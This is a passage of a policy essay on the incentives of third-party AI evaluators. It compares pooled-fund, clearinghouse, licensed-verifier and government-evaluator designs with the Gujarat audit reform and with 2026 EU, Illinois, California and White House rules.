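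Credit ratings offer some evidence for the third part of the calculation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

The calculation includes only money. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access could still lose that access under any of these arrangements, unless the law requires the developer to grant it.

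### Proposals for AI

A July 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press would create a shared AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, so a company that invested $100 billion would pay $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them to a different company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

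The fund depends on companies choosing to contribute. If six companies pay equal shares and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a sixth of its income. Developers would then put pressure on the fund instead of the evaluator, who would be better protected than before. The plan also doesn't specify who would see the results, so a developer might still publish only the flattering ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This is close to the first two parts of the Gujarat package, although neutral assignment need not be random. The proposal's weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline.

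Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would require companies to pay into a fund with its own administrator. The evaluators would be independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. These organisations would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan, and a committee would choose among the qualified bidders by rotation or competition. The company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick its own evaluator.

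Their proposal is also the most specific about who sees the results:

- The company and the body that licenses evaluators receive the full report.
- Regulators and courts receive it when they need to act on it.
- The public receives a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.
- The fund's administrator receives no findings.

Under the last rule, the administrator wouldn't know what an evaluator found and so couldn't reward her for favorable findings. The fund would instead pay her when she reached agreed milestones. Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve some money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. No other proposal here comes as close to Gujarat's re-checks. If a company withheld information, the evaluator could report that there wasn't enough evidence instead of giving the company a pass.

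Evaluators also couldn't sell the company advice on fixing the problems they found. Tech Policy Press gives the standard example of this conflict, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of the fraud that later brought Enron down.

The drawback is that most of the supporting institutions, including the licensing body, the fund's administrator and the bodies that would certify individual evaluators, don't exist yet or have no mandate to do this work. Kalkar and colleagues also work for organisations involved in evaluating AI, which might compete for the fund's contracts, so their interest in the idea is similar to that of the evaluators who wrote AEF-1.

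Existing institutions show which parts are practical. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that it can't revoke. The trust started with $130 million for six years, and Meta can't have a member's contract ended unless the trustees agree. This protects individual members well, but the board as a whole still relies on Meta to top up the trust. The US government and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, so neither can end its funding alone, though both might dislike the same finding. The institute uses separate committees to oversee and review its research.

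Politics may be a bigger obstacle to reform than design is. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had publicly supported requiring public companies to change auditors regularly, but the United States didn't adopt the idea.

### Government evaluators

A government agency could also test AI systems with its own staff. It would assign the work, pay staff the same salary whatever they found, and send the full results to a body that might have the power to act on them. Taxpayers don't have to bear the whole cost. Under a 1992 law, US drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews of their trials, but the FDA still decides whether to approve the drugs.

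| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Can a developer stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment fund | The fund, run by a non-profit | Mainly AI companies | Yes |
| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Companies that opt in | Yes |
| Verification organisations | The fund's administrator and a committee | Companies, by law | Not where the law requires an evaluation |
| Government evaluators | An agency | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | Depends on the law |

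Government staff can still have ties to the companies they test. An evaluator on a civil servant's salary may hope for a much better-paid job at a developer. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps as one reason to keep a licensing body outside government. A cooling-off period before such a move would reduce the temptation but make recruitment somewhat harder.

The government also has interests. It may want its own country's AI companies to beat foreign ones, or plan to use their models in its armed forces. The White House has recently been an enthusiastic partner of the industry. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms of the White House's September accord with AI companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Staff at a federal agency might reasonably hesitate to contradict that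 message. A government could also exaggerate a danger, for instance to justify restrictions on a foreign model.

The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make US agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. This only partly solves the problem, because the clearinghouse that would accredit and assign the auditors would also be a federal body, and whoever controlled it could influence those decisions. Testing by agencies in several countries would be a better check. Agencies with different interests are less likely to make the same convenient mistake, so their agreement would be stronger evidence than a single agency's verdict.

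A government can also fail by ignoring the results. In Gujarat, the regulator assumed the old audits were wrong, so its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

### The rules in December 2026

None of the main rules on outside evaluation of advanced AI uses random assignment or a pooled fund. They differ in how much independence they require.

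The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, and its code of practice describes when they need independent outside evaluators. In July 2026, the AI Office, which checks whether developers comply, proposed scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This is the AI Office's current view and may change.

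That standard is stricter than the corresponding rule in AEF-1, because a developer can influence an evaluator without controlling it. The word "operational" might even rule out embedded evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations attended the AI Office's workshop on the proposal, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office had selected the organisations partly for their experience in evaluating such models, so people who may later be scored had a say in how the scoring works. A public authority makes the final decisions here, whereas evaluators made them for AEF-1.

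Scoring evaluators helps to exclude unsuitable ones. But a developer that can choose among evaluators with good scores can still pick the most lenient, so evaluators who want to be rehired have the same incentive to be lenient.

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from these companies, but the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. Financial independence is hard to define when the client pays the auditor. The phrase presumably rules out owning shares in the company and relying heavily on its fees, but without a licensing authority, the developer and the auditor will at first decide how much reliance is too much.

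If the developer chooses its auditor, a yearly audit requirement that never expires also gives the auditor more future contracts to lose. Illinois could reduce this conflict of interest by capping the number of years an auditor can serve one developer or by assigning auditors itself.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, may supply some of the missing definitions. It lets a state agency designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use them, but a developer that needs an audit for Illinois could cite its auditor's Californian designation as evidence of independence.

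The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the least demanding arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no set date to finish. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance.

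Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter definitions, but the accord is public, so readers can check the claim.

The companies will choose and hire their own auditors, so the auditors' incentives to get rehired will not change. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design a developer's safety controls and then reviews them. Another might accept a scope so narrow that customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. If Desai has read the accord correctly, a company could keep its promise with either kind of audit. The White House could fix some of this with little effort by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, what the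 auditor will examine and any other business between the two.

### When only a few people can do the test

Random assignment works best when one evaluator can easily replace another. This was largely true in Gujarat, where every auditor measured the same pollutants by the same standard procedures and a visit took about a day. More audit firms volunteered than the new system needed.

The pool of evaluators is much smaller for testing whether an AI system can help with a particular biological weapon. Suppose 60 biologists in a country know the hazard well enough, but only 15 of them have the security clearance to see the test material. If 5 of those 15 have no tie to the developer and 2 of those 5 are free this month, the draw is between two people. Governments grant the clearances, so their preferences can also affect who is in the draw.

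Choosing at random between even two experts is useful, because neither can improve her chance of getting the next test by pleasing the developer. A single available expert may also be fairly safe from pressure if the law requires the test, since the developer has to come back to her whatever she writes. She could then demand a high price for a good report, but fixed fees would prevent that, as they did in Gujarat. The worst case is a voluntary test with a single expert, because a developer that dislikes her report can stop testing.

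Dividing the work also helps. Only a few people may be able to design tasks about a rare hazard, but many more biologists could grade the answers if the dangerous details were removed or the grading criteria were clear enough. An outside body could appoint one of the few experts to write the tasks, and could draw the graders at random from the larger group. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly let specialists work as subcontractors when no single organisation has all the expertise.

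Rotation takes more work in AI than it did in Gujarat, because each new evaluator has to learn the company's data and systems. Appointing an evaluator for a few years seems a better compromise than appointing a new one for every model, particularly if the evaluator can't return afterwards.

Re-checks are the hardest part to copy, because a second team can measure dust again, but there may be no correct answer to compare a biologist's grade with. In the earlier example, 7 of the 50 answers were arguable. A random re-check of 20% would cover 10 answers, including only one or two of the arguable ones, so it would rarely reveal that a grader had given the developer the benefit of the doubt on all seven. Even if the second grader disagreed, both grades might be defensible. It would be better to have a second person grade every arguable answer without knowing which company made the model or what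 the first grader decided.

The large number of dust readings just below the limit exposed Gujarat's auditors, and a regulator could run a similar check on AI evaluations. If it received the score and threshold from every evaluation, it could look for models that pass by suspiciously small margins. Developers may have honest reasons to aim just below a threshold, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledged factories might, so the regulator would need some independent tests for comparison. With only a few dozen evaluations a year, it might take several years to tell a real pattern from chance.
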